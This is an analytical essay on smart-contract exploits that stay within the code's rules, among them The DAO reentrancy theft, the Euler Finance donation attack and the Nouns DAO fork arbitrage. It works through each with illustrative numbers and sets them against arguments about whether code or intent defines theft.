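# Smart contract exploits that follow the rules as written, through splitting, front-running and open ownership

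## What a smart contract enforces and what its authors meant

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs exactly as written when someone calls it. A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers keep identical copies, so that no single operator can quietly alter an entry. Smart contracts first came into wide use on Ethereum, a blockchain network launched in 2015. People use them to trade, lend and pool investments without a bank or clerk to approve each payment, so any payment the code allows goes through.

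Someone can read a smart contract's code, find a series of permitted calls that gives them far more than its authors wanted anyone to have, and make those calls without forging anything or guessing a password. In June 2016 someone drained The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum, and people have argued ever since about whether a person who does this is a thief.

### Accounts, transactions and blocks

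Ethereum has two types of account, both of which can hold and send ether (ETH), the network's currency, and interact with contracts. Code controls a contract account. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's own documentation, describes an externally owned account as "controlled by anyone with the private keys". A private key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign instructions. A thief who copies a key from a stolen laptop controls the account as fully as the person who created it, and the network cannot tell them apart.

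According to *Account Types, Gas, and Transactions*, part of the early Ethereum Homestead documentation, a contract's code runs only when triggered by a transaction or a call from another contract. A transaction is a signed instruction from an externally owned account, such as "pay this address" or "run this function with these inputs". Once running, the code can perform operations of any complexity, change the contract's permanent records and call other contracts. Those contracts can call others, so a single transaction can run a dozen contracts.

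The sender's wallet passes the signed transaction to a node, a computer that runs the network's software. The node checks it, adds it to its mempool and forwards it to other nodes. The mempool holds submitted transactions, which are visible there before they enter a block, an ordered batch of transactions. Cyfrin Updraft's *the lifecycle of a transaction*, from a course for contract developers, compares the mempool to a waiting room. A block producer chooses which transactions to include and in what order, executes them and, as Etherscan's *Understanding Ethereum Accounts* describes, sends the resulting changes to the rest of the network. So strangers can read a transaction before it takes effect, and its sender doesn't control what runs before it.

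Besu's *Transaction validation*, the manual of one program for running a node, lists seven checks. The nonce, a running count of the sender's transactions, must be high enough. The transaction must be well formed and name the right chain, the sender must be valid and have permission, and the balance and gas limit must be sufficient. None of these checks concerns the transaction's purpose, so a call that empties a fund passes on the same terms as a small withdrawal.

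Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Every step of a program uses some, the sender sets a limit in advance, and execution stops if the gas runs out. An Ethereum transaction is atomic, which means that its steps either all take effect or all fail. If the last step fails, the transaction "reverts" and every balance returns to where it stood at the start, except for the fee. (A contract can also catch the failure of a call it made to another contract and carry on, which has caused losses of its own.) Base's *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle*, the documentation of a separate network built on Ethereum's model, states that a transaction included in a block incurs execution fees even if it reverts. A failed attempt therefore usually costs the sender only the fee for the computation.

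### Tokens, pools and flash loans

A token is an asset whose ownership a contract records in a table of addresses and balances. You own 100 units of token A if A's table lists 100 next to your address. A contract that trades tokens therefore has to call the token contracts, which other people wrote.

A liquidity pool is a contract that holds two or more tokens and trades them at a price that a formula sets. In the simplest common design, the constant-product pool, the formula is a multiplication. Call the pool's reserves of the two tokens *x* and *y*. Every trade must leave the product *xy* where it was. If a trader pays in an amount Δx of the first token, the pool pays out an amount Δy of the second such that

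(x + Δx)(y − Δy) = xy, which gives Δy = y·Δx / (x + Δx).

If someone sells 100 A to a pool that holds 1,000 A and 1,000 B and charges no fee, the pool then has 1,100 A. To keep the product of its reserves at 1,000,000, it must hold 1,000,000 / 1,100 = 909.1 B, so it pays out the other 90.9. The reserves implied a price of one B for one A before the trade, so the seller might have hoped for 100 B. The seller receives 9.1 B less because the trade itself moved the price.

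The price stays lower afterwards, so a second person who sells 100 A into the same pool receives only 75.8 B, about 15 less than the first. Selling first therefore brings in more money. Splitting a trade gains nothing here, because two sales of 50 A bring 47.6 B and then 43.3 B, which again makes 90.9. Under many rules in other contracts, splitting changes the total.

Atomic transactions make flash loans possible, a kind of credit with no real counterpart in ordinary finance. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If a second pool holds 1,320 A and 1,000 B, B has a higher price there than in the first pool. A person who owns no tokens can borrow 100 A, sell them in the first pool for 90.9 B, sell the B in the second pool for 110 A, repay the 100 A and keep 10 A, less any charge for the loan. If the second pool had paid only 99 A, the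 repayment would have failed and the whole transaction would have reverted, leaving the lender's tokens where they were. The lender therefore does not need to know who the borrower is or what the borrower owns.

Few people would object to that trade, which pulls two prices closer together. But the same loan is available for any other sequence of calls. Designers may have relied, without realizing it, on most people being unable to get a million dollars for an afternoon, and the loan removes that protection.

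### Buterin's claim about implementation and intent

Two days after the attack on The DAO, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin claimed in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016) that every theft or loss involving a smart contract is a difference between implementation and intent. The implementation is the code that runs, and the intent is what the contract's authors and users meant it to allow and forbid. Where the two are the same, he argued, a "theft" is really a donation, since the money went where everybody had agreed it could go. A "loss" is voluntary money-burning, which is also a gift, because destroying some ether makes everyone else's ether a little scarcer.

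The post lists the major bugs in Ethereum contracts up to that date, and most of them fit the claim. In two contracts, the programmers had mixed up names. A casino generated its random numbers from a seed that anyone could read, and it is clear without any documentation that its programmers did not want players to predict the numbers. Other failures destroyed or froze money without enriching a thief. For example, a plain payment gave the recipient only 2,300 gas, so a recipient contract that needed more could not accept it, and loops over long lists ran into the gas limit.

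Buterin described the last group on the list as game-theoretic weaknesses so subtle that people debate whether they are bugs. His example was The DAO, which also appears higher on the list under an ordinary programming error, so one contract could evidently have both kinds of flaw.

That last group led him to his second claim, which is that intent is too complicated for anyone to write down in full, a thought he took from research on AI safety. His illustration proceeds by steps. One might want a rule that nobody can just take 10,000 ETH from a fund like The DAO. But the fund may have approved the payment, because the recipient did valuable work. But then the recipient may have obtained the approval by gaming the vote. And what counts as gaming a vote? From there he went on to three cases that he left as questions:

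- What about "splitting"? In The DAO this was the name of the exit rule, by which an investor could leave with a share of the money. More generally it means dividing one action, or one participant, into several so that a rule treats the parts differently from the whole.
- What about front-running in a blockchain-based market? This is the use of knowledge of a pending transaction to place one's own ahead of it.
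- If a contract names an "owner" who may collect fees, what if the ability of anyone at all to become the owner was part of the rules?

He concluded that no theorem can establish "fairness". A programmer can prove that code satisfies a list of fairness claims, but the list can grow so long that it may well contain a mistake.

The first claim is partly a definition, as Buterin says, so no counterexample could refute it. Under that definition, a person accused of theft can no longer settle the matter by pointing at the code, and the accuser has to show what was meant. But the claim leaves open whose meaning counts, which creates a gap in the donation argument. If an author deliberately hides a trapdoor in a contract and later uses it to empty the contract, the implementation matches the author's intent, yet the depositors have plainly donated nothing. Buterin saw this case and, near the end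 of the post, treated "malicious bugs" as an additional concern. The definition covers it only if "intent" includes what the users took the contract to be.

### Sirer's objection

Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell University who had called for a moratorium on The DAO before the attack, was not sure that the attack counted as a hack. He wrote in Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* that one needs a specification to call some behaviour a hack or a bug. A specification is an explicit statement of intended behaviour, separate from the code, that the code can be checked against. The DAO had none, and its code contained hardly any comments to show what the developers had been thinking. Sirer called the code "its own fine print" and wrote that the attacker had read it better than its developers had.

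Sirer was also sure that if the attacker had lost money to The DAO by mistake, the developers would have kept it and told him that this is how programmatic money works. He argued that people who would enforce the code against a user who makes a mistake cannot appeal to something beyond the code when another user profits from it.

In lecture slides on program verification, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey defines correctness only with respect to a given specification, and warns that without one "the bugs are in the eye of the beholder".

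But the conclusion goes further than the premise allows, and Sirer did not quite keep to it himself. He describes the flaw as permitting several withdrawals "when only one should be allowed", and further down the post he calls the attacker "a thief". There was no document to set that limit. He knew it as any reader would, because nobody would put money into a fund from which the first person to notice the flaw could withdraw the same share again and again.

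So an intent can be clear without being written down, and Buterin has the stronger argument on this point. Sirer's point is strongest when it is about evidence. When nobody has written the intent down, people reconstruct it after the money is gone, and those people tend to be the ones who lost it. This hardly matters for a fund that paid out the same share many times, but it matters a lot for a trader who paid to go first in a queue, because the loser may sincerely believe that everyone understood the intent when the winner had never heard of it.

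### Three different failures

Buterin's single gap between code and intent is easier to work with if we put a specification between the two. The code can fail to match the specification, the specification can fail to match what people wanted, or people may never have decided what they wanted. The constant-product pool can illustrate all three.

**Code that departs from a written specification.** The pool's specification states that no trade may lower the product of the reserves, but the programmer rounds payouts up to the next whole token. A sale of 100 A then brings 91 B, which leaves 1,100 A and 909 B and lowers the product from 1,000,000 to 999,900. A tester can find this error by comparing the code with the specification, without knowing what anyone intended. Even careful developers can miss such errors. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, an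 essay on formal verification (mathematical proof that code satisfies a stated specification), describes one in a cryptographic library whose developers had verified parts of it. The library produced different keys and signatures from identical inputs on different machines because a function passed the wrong parameters to a shift operation. The developers had not finished the proofs for that part of the code.

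**A specification that departs from intent.** Suppose the code rounds correctly, so that no trade ever lowers the product, but it also contains a function that lets anyone withdraw the reserves. Because a withdrawal is not a trade, the code satisfies the specification and a proof of this would be valid, yet the depositors can lose everything. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* discusses a harmless real case. Several people had written proven-correct versions of leftpad, a tiny program that pads text to a given width. A critic then showed that at least one version adds too few dashes before a Hebrew letter with several marks, because it counts each mark as a character where a reader sees a single letter. According to the newsletter, "correct" can mean something different to the user than what was proved.

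Sometimes nobody has settled what a contract should allow. Suppose someone sees a pending sale of 100 A in the mempool, pays the block producer for an earlier place and sells 100 A first. The faster seller gets 90.9 B and the original seller gets 75.8 B. The code works and the product of the reserves stays constant. Perhaps nobody asked the pool's authors whether they meant to allow this. The original seller feels robbed, while the faster one may think that a public market belongs to whoever pays for speed. The people who deposited the reserves are in the same position either way. Neither more careful programming nor a longer specification would help until somebody decides what the specification should require.

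A rough way to tell an unsettled intent from a badly specified one is to imagine asking the contract's authors and users about the case before any money was at stake. If nearly all of them would have given the same answer, the intent existed and the specification missed it. If they would have disagreed, the intent was unsettled. The test is imprecise because people can't reliably report what they would have said. Where there is no specification, as with The DAO, the first two failures merge because the code can only be compared directly with what people wanted, which is what Sirer complained about.

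### The 2026 restatement

Ten years later, Buterin broadened the idea. In a post on X on 22 February 2026, partly quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik's New Take on Security & Human Intent*, he wrote that the goal of security is to "minimize the divergence between the user's intent, and the actual behavior of the ...". He added that user experience could be defined in the same way. As Shibu summarizes it in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security*, the difference is that security deals with rare, costly cases, especially those where an opponent is trying to widen the gap.

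Buterin again said that perfect security is impossible, because a user's intent is "an extremely complex object that the user themselves does not have easy access to", as quoted in U.Today's *Buterin Wants to Redefine Ethereum's Security*. Even a goal as simple as sending 1 ETH to Bob is hard to specify. The user means a person, but the network accepts only an address, which may belong to an impostor or to someone who has stolen Bob's key. If the blockchain has split into two versions, people may also dispute which coin is the real ETH. A goal like privacy is harder still to specify. Encryption hides what a message contains, but the record of who wrote to whom, and when, can reveal just as much, and whether that leak is trivial or disastrous depends on the person.

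As a remedy, Buterin proposed redundancy, in which users state what they want in several overlapping ways and "the system only acts when these specifications are aligned with each other". A wallet might simulate a payment's result before the user confirms, apply a spending limit, and require a second key for large sums. In the essay of May 2026, he applied the same reasoning to programming, using a short program that computes Fibonacci numbers. Its author states the intention as a formula, through the types of the inputs and outputs, and as a list of known answers. Any conflict among the three means that at least one is wrong, and if there is none, the author has probably written what they meant, though the same oversight can still affect all three.

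The later writings also fill the gap that the trapdoor exposed in 2016. The May essay defines software as "correct" when it behaves as the user understands the developer to have intended, and "secure" when it neither violates the user's expectations nor harms the user's interests. Software with a trapdoor hidden by its author is neither. This works well for a wallet, which has one user at a time, but a pool has many. The two people racing to sell 100 A are both users of the pool, and each intends to be first. No implementation can satisfy both intentions, so someone still has to decide which of the two expectations the contract should protect.

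## Rules that are safe alone and unsafe together

The DAO's investors wanted different things and had no manager to settle their disagreements. They voted on how to spend the fund, and anyone who disliked its direction could leave. Each rule had a sensible purpose, but most of the trouble came from rule interaction, in which several rules together produce an outcome that none produces alone. Three critics published a list of such outcomes about three weeks before the attack.

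### Voting, curators and the split

DAO stands for "decentralized autonomous organization", an association that runs on a contract and has no managers. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) describes The DAO's rules in detail. For 27 days from 30 April 2016, anyone could send the contract ether and receive tokens, at a price that rose from 1 to 1.5 ether per 100 tokens. The fund collected about 11.5 million ether, worth some $150 million at the time and roughly 15% of all ether in existence. Each token carried a vote and a claim to a share of the fund.

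Anyone who wanted money from the fund had to submit a proposal, and the contract paid only addresses on a whitelist. Eleven curators kept the list, and five signatures were enough to change it. Their task was to keep out malicious proposals, above all one in which a bloc with 53% of the votes awards itself the whole fund. They weren't supposed to judge whether an investment was good.

Token holders then voted for at least 14 days. A proposal passed if yes votes outnumbered no votes and holders voted with enough of the tokens, from 20% of the total for a small payment to 53% for a very large one. A holder who had voted could not change the vote, sell the tokens or leave until voting closed. This lock prevented anyone from voting, passing the tokens to a second account and voting again.

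Investors who wanted out could sell their tokens, but to get ether from the fund itself they had to use the exit rule, the "split". An investor submitted a special proposal that named a new curator, usually themselves. After seven days, whatever the result of the vote, the proposer and everyone who had voted yes could move their shares into a new contract with the same code, a "child DAO". The child had its own 27-day creation period, which brought the wait to 34 days. After that the investor, as the child's curator, could whitelist an address of their own and vote to send it the entire balance.

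### Weaknesses that needed no coding error

On 26 May 2016 Mark and his co-authors asked the curators to admit no proposals until someone had repaired the rules. They listed seven concerns, none of which depended on a programming mistake. The attacks would have worked even if the code had done exactly what its programmers wanted.

A fund that lets members split off, but locks their tokens once they vote, discourages them from voting no. Suppose the fund has 1,000 ether and 1,000 tokens, and a member with 10 tokens thinks a proposal to spend 200 ether is worthless. The member can safely take out 10 ether by starting a split at least seven days before the deadline. If they vote no instead and the proposal fails, their tokens are still worth 10 ether. If it passes, the lock keeps them in the fund while it pays, and their tokens are then worth 8 ether. Opponents can avoid this risk by leaving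 instead of voting. The lock doesn't deter supporters, because they want to stay in the fund anyway. Mark and colleagues expected yes votes to arrive throughout the voting period and no votes to arrive late, if at all.

A large investor could wait until the last moment and then cast a block of yes votes for a self-serving proposal that everyone had assumed was failing. One investor already held 7.7% of the tokens, and with a 20% quorum, a little over 10% could be enough to win.

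A **stalking attack** is possible because splits happen in public. Suppose a member leaves with 10 ether, and a stalker buys tokens in the child for 12 ether during its creation period. The stalker now has 12 of 22 votes, about 55%. As curator, the member can prevent theft by refusing to whitelist the stalker, but the stalker can vote down every payment the member proposes. If the member splits again into a grandchild, the stalker can follow. The stalker can also split to withdraw their own money, so they risk little and can demand a ransom. Even a rumour of stalking could be profitable, because members afraid to split would sell their tokens cheaply, perhaps to the person who spread the rumour.

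The curators were there to stop a 53% bloc from voting itself the whole fund. In a split majority takeover, the bloc could instead make ten proposals, each sending a tenth of the fund to a different recipient. Each proposal would look like an ordinary investment with majority support. The only problem is that the voters and the recipients are the same people, which the contract doesn't show because it records only addresses.

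In a concurrent tie-down, an attacker makes a popular, harmless proposal with a long voting period, and members who vote on it lock their tokens until voting closes. The attacker then makes a harmful proposal with a shorter voting period. Members who voted on the first proposal cannot leave the fund before it pays for the second, so their only defence is to notice the harmful proposal and outvote it.

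There was a similar problem with the surplus that late investors had paid above 1 ether per 100 tokens, about 275,000 ether in all. The contract kept this surplus separate until the fund had spent an equal amount on proposals, and members who left before then gave up their claim to it. An attacker who frightened other members into leaving therefore raised the value of the remaining tokens. The gain was small unless nearly everybody left, but a member could profit from making a terrible proposal even if it had no chance of passing.

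Most of these attacks rely partly on a rule that protects somebody. The lock prevents double voting, and the public record lets members see what is happening. To prevent stalking, Mark and his co-authors proposed a function that would immediately pay a departing member's share to an ordinary address. They also proposed a grace period after each vote, so that the losing side could leave before the fund spent the money. The grace period would have removed the bias against voting no while keeping the lock.

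### The June exploit

On 17 June 2016 an attacker began draining the fund through the split. Daian worked out the method from the public code and the blockchain record within about a day (*Analysis of the DAO exploit*, 2016).

The weakness, called reentrancy, lets someone call a contract again before the first call has finished updating the contract's records. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares it to a cash machine that checks the balance, hands over the money and only then deducts the amount. This order is harmless if the customer can't do anything between the payment and the deduction, but in The DAO a caller could request another withdrawal during that gap.

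Take the same fund of 1,000 ether and 1,000 tokens, and an attacker who holds 10 tokens through a contract of their own.

1. The attacker submits an ordinary split proposal and waits seven days. The real one had the title "Lonely, so Lonely", and nobody had a reason to look at it twice.
2. The attacker's contract calls the split function, which works out that 10 tokens are worth 10 ether and moves 10 ether to the child DAO.
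3. The split function is not finished. Before it records that the caller's tokens are gone, it calls another function to pay out any reward that the caller has earned from the fund's past investments.
4. That payment goes to the attacker's contract, and receiving a payment causes the contract's code to run. The code calls the split function again.
5. The fund's records still show 10 tokens, so another 10 ether move to the child, and the reward payment hands control to the attacker's contract once more.

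A plain payment comes with too little gas to start another call, but the reward function used a form of payment that passes on all the gas the sender has left. The fund had earned almost no rewards, but this didn't prevent another call, because the function made its payment even when the amount was zero.

A limit on how deeply calls can nest kept this to about 30 repetitions, or 300 ether in the example. As the calls finished, the code would have set the attacker's balance to zero, leaving no tokens for another round. To avoid this, the attacker's contract used the innermost call to transfer its 10 tokens to a second account. The code then zeroed a balance that was already zero, and the second account could start a new round with the 10 tokens. Each payout stayed at 10 ether as the fund shrank, because the code used a value per token that it had recorded once for that proposal.

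Daian found that neither function was vulnerable on its own. The reward function did not give anyone more than their reward, and the split function would have been safe if nothing had interrupted it. He suspected that this was why so many reviewers had missed the flaw, since they tend to read functions one at a time and assume that a call to a safe function is safe.

The DAO's programmers had just repaired the reward function for a planned version 1.1. The repaired function recorded the reward as paid before it sent the money, so a second call would calculate a reward of zero. But the function would still send a payment of zero, which would run the recipient's code, so the same attack would have emptied version 1.1.

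I think the theft from The DAO involved both a coding error and an interaction between rules, which fits Buterin's decision to put The DAO on his list of bugs twice. Moving a few lines so that the split function cleared the balance before paying anyone would have stopped the theft, but no such change would stop a stalker. Sirer writes that the attacker exploited "some of the vulnerabilities we warned about", but reentrancy is not among the seven concerns in the May paper, though the paper did identify the exit process as dangerous. The attacker also voted yes on other members' split proposals, gaining access to their child DAOs much as a stalker would, and those child DAOs had the same flaw as the parent.

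Programmers have known a simple remedy for reentrancy for a decade. But in *SoK*, Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025) still classify seven of the 50 large exploits they studied from 2022 to 2025 as reentrancy, with losses of about $119 million.

### The waiting period and the hard fork

The attacker took ether worth roughly $60 million. Sirer put this at 5% of all ether, with another 10% still at risk in the fund. That means the attacker took about a third of what investors had put in, or a little under 4 million ether.

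The stolen ether was in a child DAO, which had the same rules as its parent. Its creation period ran for 27 days, until mid-July, and a proposal to pay out the balance then needed at least 14 days of voting. The attacker could not spend any of the ether before the end of July, and everyone could see where it was. The long exit that made stalking possible also made the theft reversible. If The DAO had adopted instant withdrawal, as the critics had proposed in May, and kept the reentrancy flaw, the attacker could have sold the ether the same day.

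The community used the time to argue about a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that older versions of the software reject. Everyone who runs a node has to choose which version to run. This fork would return the ether to the investors through a one-off correction to the ledger.

Supporters said the investors' intent was obvious, and reversing the theft would not take anything from an innocent buyer because the attacker had not passed the ether on. They also worried about leaving so much of the currency with someone who had shown such hostility to the network. Opponents replied that people used Ethereum because nobody could rewrite its ledger, and that rewriting it once would make it harder to refuse a government or a powerful company later. They added that the investors had chosen to trust the code, and that people who had lost ether to earlier contract bugs had received no such help,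 so the rescue seemed to depend on the size of the loss and on who had suffered it.

The fork took effect on 20 July 2016. Sirer, who a month earlier had been unsure whether the attack was a hack, opened champagne with Buterin. A minority kept running the old rules, which let the attacker's withdrawals stand, and their network became Ethereum Classic. Sirer puts its market value today at far less than 1% of Ethereum's.

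The fork's supporters had the better case about this theft, but no one has given a good answer to the argument about fairness to earlier victims. Nor would a fork work against most thefts. This one was possible because the fund was so large that everyone on the network cared, and because the attacker could not move the money for over a month. If an attacker can finish in one transaction and convert the proceeds, nobody has time to vote.

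### Euler Finance and the donation function

Euler was a lending service on Ethereum that opened in December 2021. Its developers had paid for more audits than usual and offered a $1 million reward for reports of serious bugs. On 13 March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from it through a function the developers had added to make the service safer.

Users of Euler deposited tokens as collateral and borrowed against them. An account was healthy if its collateral exceeded its debt by a set margin. If it became unhealthy, anyone could liquidate it by taking over some of its debt and collateral worth more than that debt. The liquidator kept the difference as a reward for acting before the shortfall grew.

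Euler Labs' *War & Peace*, the company's account of the attack, describes the function's origin. A researcher had reported that the first person to deposit in a new market could lose the deposit to someone who front-ran them. The developers' solution worked for new markets but not for some existing ones, where they needed a way to correct an internal exchange rate. So they added a function that let users donate part of their deposit to Euler's reserves. The firm that audited the change also insured Euler for up to $10 million, so it had a financial reason to be careful. The patch went live by July 2022.

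The donation function did not check whether the donor's account was still healthy afterwards. Verma points out in *Euler Finance Exploit Analysis* that Euler's ordinary transfers of collateral did make this check. Euler Labs says nobody noticed the missing check for eight months because no honest user would want to give away enough to become insolvent.

An attacker with two accounts does have a reason to do it. Nightingale (2024), in *How did the Euler Finance hack happen?*, reports about 411 million in collateral, 390 million in debt and a donation of 100 million for one of the transactions. With slightly rounder numbers and a liquidation discount of 20%, the steps are:

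1. The attacker takes a flash loan of 30 tokens and deposits them. Euler allowed users to count what they borrowed as collateral for more borrowing, so the first account builds up to 420 in collateral and 390 in debt. It is healthy, and its owner's stake is still 30.
2. The first account donates 100 to the reserves. It now has 320 in collateral and 390 in debt.
3. The attacker's second account liquidates the first. It receives all 320 of the collateral and, because of the discount, takes on only 256 of the debt.
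4. The second account settles its debt and withdraws the remaining 64. The attacker repays the flash loan of 30 and keeps 34.

The first account is left with a debt of 134 and no collateral. The donation added 100 to the reserves, so the depositors and the protocol together are short by 34, the amount the attacker made.

The attacker gave away 100 and still made a profit, because the liquidation discount applied to the whole of a very large position. If users had been unable to borrow against their own borrowing, the position would have been too small for the attack to pay off. A smaller discount might also have left the attacker with a loss, and a health check would have cancelled the donation. Neither rewarding liquidators nor accepting donations is unusual for a lender.

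Euler Labs attributes the failure to a single missing line of code, while Rezaei and colleagues treat it as a design flaw and write that the code "executed exactly as intended". I think that overstates the case, because the health checks elsewhere show that the developers meant every account to stay solvent after its owner acted, and the donation function broke that requirement. But Rezaei and colleagues are right that a search for familiar programming errors would have found nothing, because each line of the function did what it appeared to do.

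The attacker returned assets worth about $240 million over three weeks of negotiation, without a fork this time. That was more than the original loss because the price of ether had risen. Euler Labs won't disclose how it got the attacker to return them.

### Nouns DAO and the exit for dissenters

The organization Nouns DAO auctions one digital picture, called a "Noun", every day. The proceeds go into a treasury, and each Noun gives its owner a vote on how to spend it. Members have spent the money on publicity, including a 32-foot donut in Los Angeles.

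Members who disliked such spending had no way to take their share and leave. In May 2023 Nouns (2023) announced a rule to protect them. The owners of 20% of all Nouns could "fork" by putting their Nouns in escrow. The contract would then create a new organization and move a proportional share of the treasury to it. Other owners would have about a week to join, during which the old organization could not carry out any proposals. This is close to the grace period The DAO's critics had wanted.

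The designers had considered a simpler rule called ragequit, which lets any member leave with a share at any time. They decided against it for the main organization because they wanted exits to be rare and to involve large groups, "to prevent potential financial abuse". But they did include ragequit in the new organizations that a fork would create. Otherwise an attacker could follow the leavers into the new organization, outvote them there, and follow them again if they forked a second time. This was the same stalking attack as seven years earlier, and letting members leave individually was a reasonable defense against it.

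Together, the two choices let members in effect ragequit from the main organization, which the designers had tried to prevent. A group with 20% of the Nouns could fork, and after a delay of about a week, each member could ragequit from the new organization with ether.

The exit mattered because Nouns cost less than their share of the treasury. The treasury had filled up when prices were high, and the daily auction went on selling Nouns for whatever people would now pay. Suppose there are 100 Nouns and 3,500 ether, or 35 ether each, and a trader wins the next auction at 28. There are now 101 Nouns and 3,528 ether, so each Noun's share is 34.93. The trader is 6.93 ahead, and the other hundred owners have lost 0.07 apiece. These gains and losses stay on paper unless an exit lets the trader turn that share into money. According to *The Nouns Arb Game*, traders who planned to do so won most of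 the auctions in 2023.

The members approved the rule in August 2023. Within weeks, *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for ‘Rage Quit’* (Nelson, 2023) reported that traders were buying Nouns to profit from the difference between their price and their share of the treasury. Some Nouns were on sale for under 30 ether in mid-August, and each departing Noun took 35.5 ether. By the time the fork took place on 15 September, 472 Nouns had joined it (The Defiant, *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork*). That was more than half of all Nouns, although the exit was meant for a minority. The new organization began with 16,750 ether and had 7,700 three days later (Blockworks, *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days*).

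A second fork followed in October, and a third had taken place by July 2024. *Heal Noun O'Clock* (2024) reports that the treasury had fallen to 40% of its $50 million peak and that traders held a large fraction of the missing money.

The 20% threshold also had the side effect of giving traders voting power, because they had to accumulate Nouns to reach it and Nouns carry votes. According to a later proposal on Tally, a website where members of such organizations vote, the traders used those votes to oppose spending. The proposal called for a lower threshold so that traders would leave sooner and gain less influence before leaving.

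Nobody received more than a proportional share, and some of those who left had sincerely objected to the spending, so it would be wrong to call all of this theft. Kelly Werder, a longtime participant, told Blockworks that the rule was still useful and compared its critics to people who give up on marriage because a friend got divorced. The designers had said they were worried about financial abuse, which suggests that they would have ruled out this use of the rule if asked. The members who voted for it might have disagreed among themselves.

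People had foreseen this, at least in outline. Tally's newsletter issue *NounsDAO* relayed a warning that a "dishonest minority" could use the fork to drain the treasury. The security firm Spearbit audited the code before launch and listed profiting from a fork in a falling market among its low-risk findings.

The same audit did stop a worse combination. In the original design, members of a new organization could make proposals as soon as everyone who had placed Nouns in escrow had claimed their new tokens, while others could keep joining for several days. With 743 Nouns in existence, 149 were enough for a fork. An attacker with 75 of those 149 could claim quickly and make a proposal while only 149 votes counted. Members who joined later would bring their shares of the treasury but have no vote on that proposal. It would pass by 75 to 74 and give the attacker control of the tokens. The attacker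 would then destroy everyone else's tokens and ragequit with the whole treasury. Spearbit recommended blocking proposals until the joining period was over, and the developers agreed.

### Why the combinations outrun the reviewers

A contract with *n* functions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ possible sets of functions. With 20 functions, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and just over a million sets. A reviewer who spends an hour on each function finishes in half a working week. Spending an hour on each pair takes more than a month of full-time work, and an hour on each group of three takes more than half a year.

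Order also matters, since Euler's attacker had to borrow before donating and donate before liquidating. With 20 functions, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, even before counting different amounts and numbers of accounts, both of which were essential to the Euler attack.

Adding a function to a contract that already has 20 gives the reviewer only one more function to read, but it adds 20 pairs of functions and doubles the number of possible sets. This makes patches dangerous. Euler's donation function was a patch, and one of the fixes that the Nouns developers made during their audit introduced a critical problem. According to verbs, the group that built the fork, only a second audit caught it.

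These figures somewhat exaggerate the difficulty. Most combinations are harmless because the functions don't interact. Two functions can interact only if one changes something the other relies on, or hands over control before it has finished, so a reviewer can look for those connections first. A rule that applies after every action, such as "no account may end up insolvent", covers all the combinations without anyone having to list them. That rule would have been enough at Euler if the developers had applied it everywhere. It would not have helped Nouns, where no account was insolvent and every payment was the right size.

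Combinations are common among the exploits that cause large losses, but it is hard to say exactly how common. Rezaei and colleagues found that only 19 of their 50 exploits rested on a code defect alone. The other 31 are not all rule interactions, because some were made possible by a human mistake, such as a wrong setting during an upgrade. A better lower estimate is 13 of the 50, the number of incidents their table lists with more than one type of vulnerability. The table also seems to count the July 2024 LI.FI theft twice. The sample consists of large, well-documented losses, so it can't give the share among exploits in general.

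Even a reviewer with unlimited time could examine only the contracts that exist on the day of the review. Anyone can later publish a new contract on Ethereum that calls the old ones. The DAO's attacker wrote a contract that responded to a payment from the fund by requesting another, and did not have to change the fund's code.

Sometimes the new contract is written in good faith. Suppose a pool updates its reserves in several steps and blocks all trades until it has finished, so that nobody can repeat The DAO attack on it. Later a lender opens elsewhere and uses the pool's reserves to value collateral. An attacker can start a withdrawal from the pool, gain control when the pool makes a payment partway through, and borrow from the lender while the half-updated reserves imply a false price. Programmers call this read-only reentrancy, because the attack only requires the lender to read the pool's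 reserves during the update. The lender did not exist when the pool was written, and the lender's developers may have checked the pool and correctly found that it was safe by itself. Rezaei and colleagues attribute a loss of $800,000 at the lender Sturdy Finance in June 2023 to this kind of attack.

The network can also change. In March 2025 the contract SIR Trading lost $355,000 through its use of a temporary form of storage that Ethereum had recently introduced.

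## Splitting one action or one participant into many

Euler's attacker needed two different functions, a donation and a liquidation. An attacker can also use a single function repeatedly, making a hundred calls for tiny amounts where its designers expected one call for a large amount. One person can pose as a hundred users, because creating an Ethereum address is free. Whether either kind of splitting is profitable depends on how a rule treats the parts compared with the whole.

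### When splitting pays

Suppose a rule charges c(x) for an action of size x. Someone who divides the action into n parts pays the charge on each part, so splitting pays whenever

c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ) < c(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

When a rule charges people, splitting is profitable if the charges on the parts add up to less than the charge on the whole. When a rule pays people, splitting is profitable if the payments for the parts add up to more than the payment for the whole. Income tax meets the first condition wherever higher incomes face higher rates, since two people who earn 50,000 each together pay less than one person who earns 100,000. Tax offices therefore check who earned what, which a contract usually cannot do.

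Rounding can produce the same effect by accident. Ethereum contracts calculate in whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, so they have to round fractions. If a contract charges a 0.3% fee and rounds it down, the fee on a payment of 999 units is 2 units instead of 2.997. If the payer splits that into three payments of 333 units, the fee on each is 0.999 units, which rounds down to zero.

If the contract rounds up instead, the charge is 3 on 999 units, 3 in total on three lots of 333, and 9 in total on nine lots of 111. Splitting can therefore reduce the total charge when the contract rounds down, but can only increase it or leave it unchanged when the contract rounds up. This is one reason for the programmers' rule of thumb that rounding should favour the protocol, meaning the contract and the people whose money it holds.

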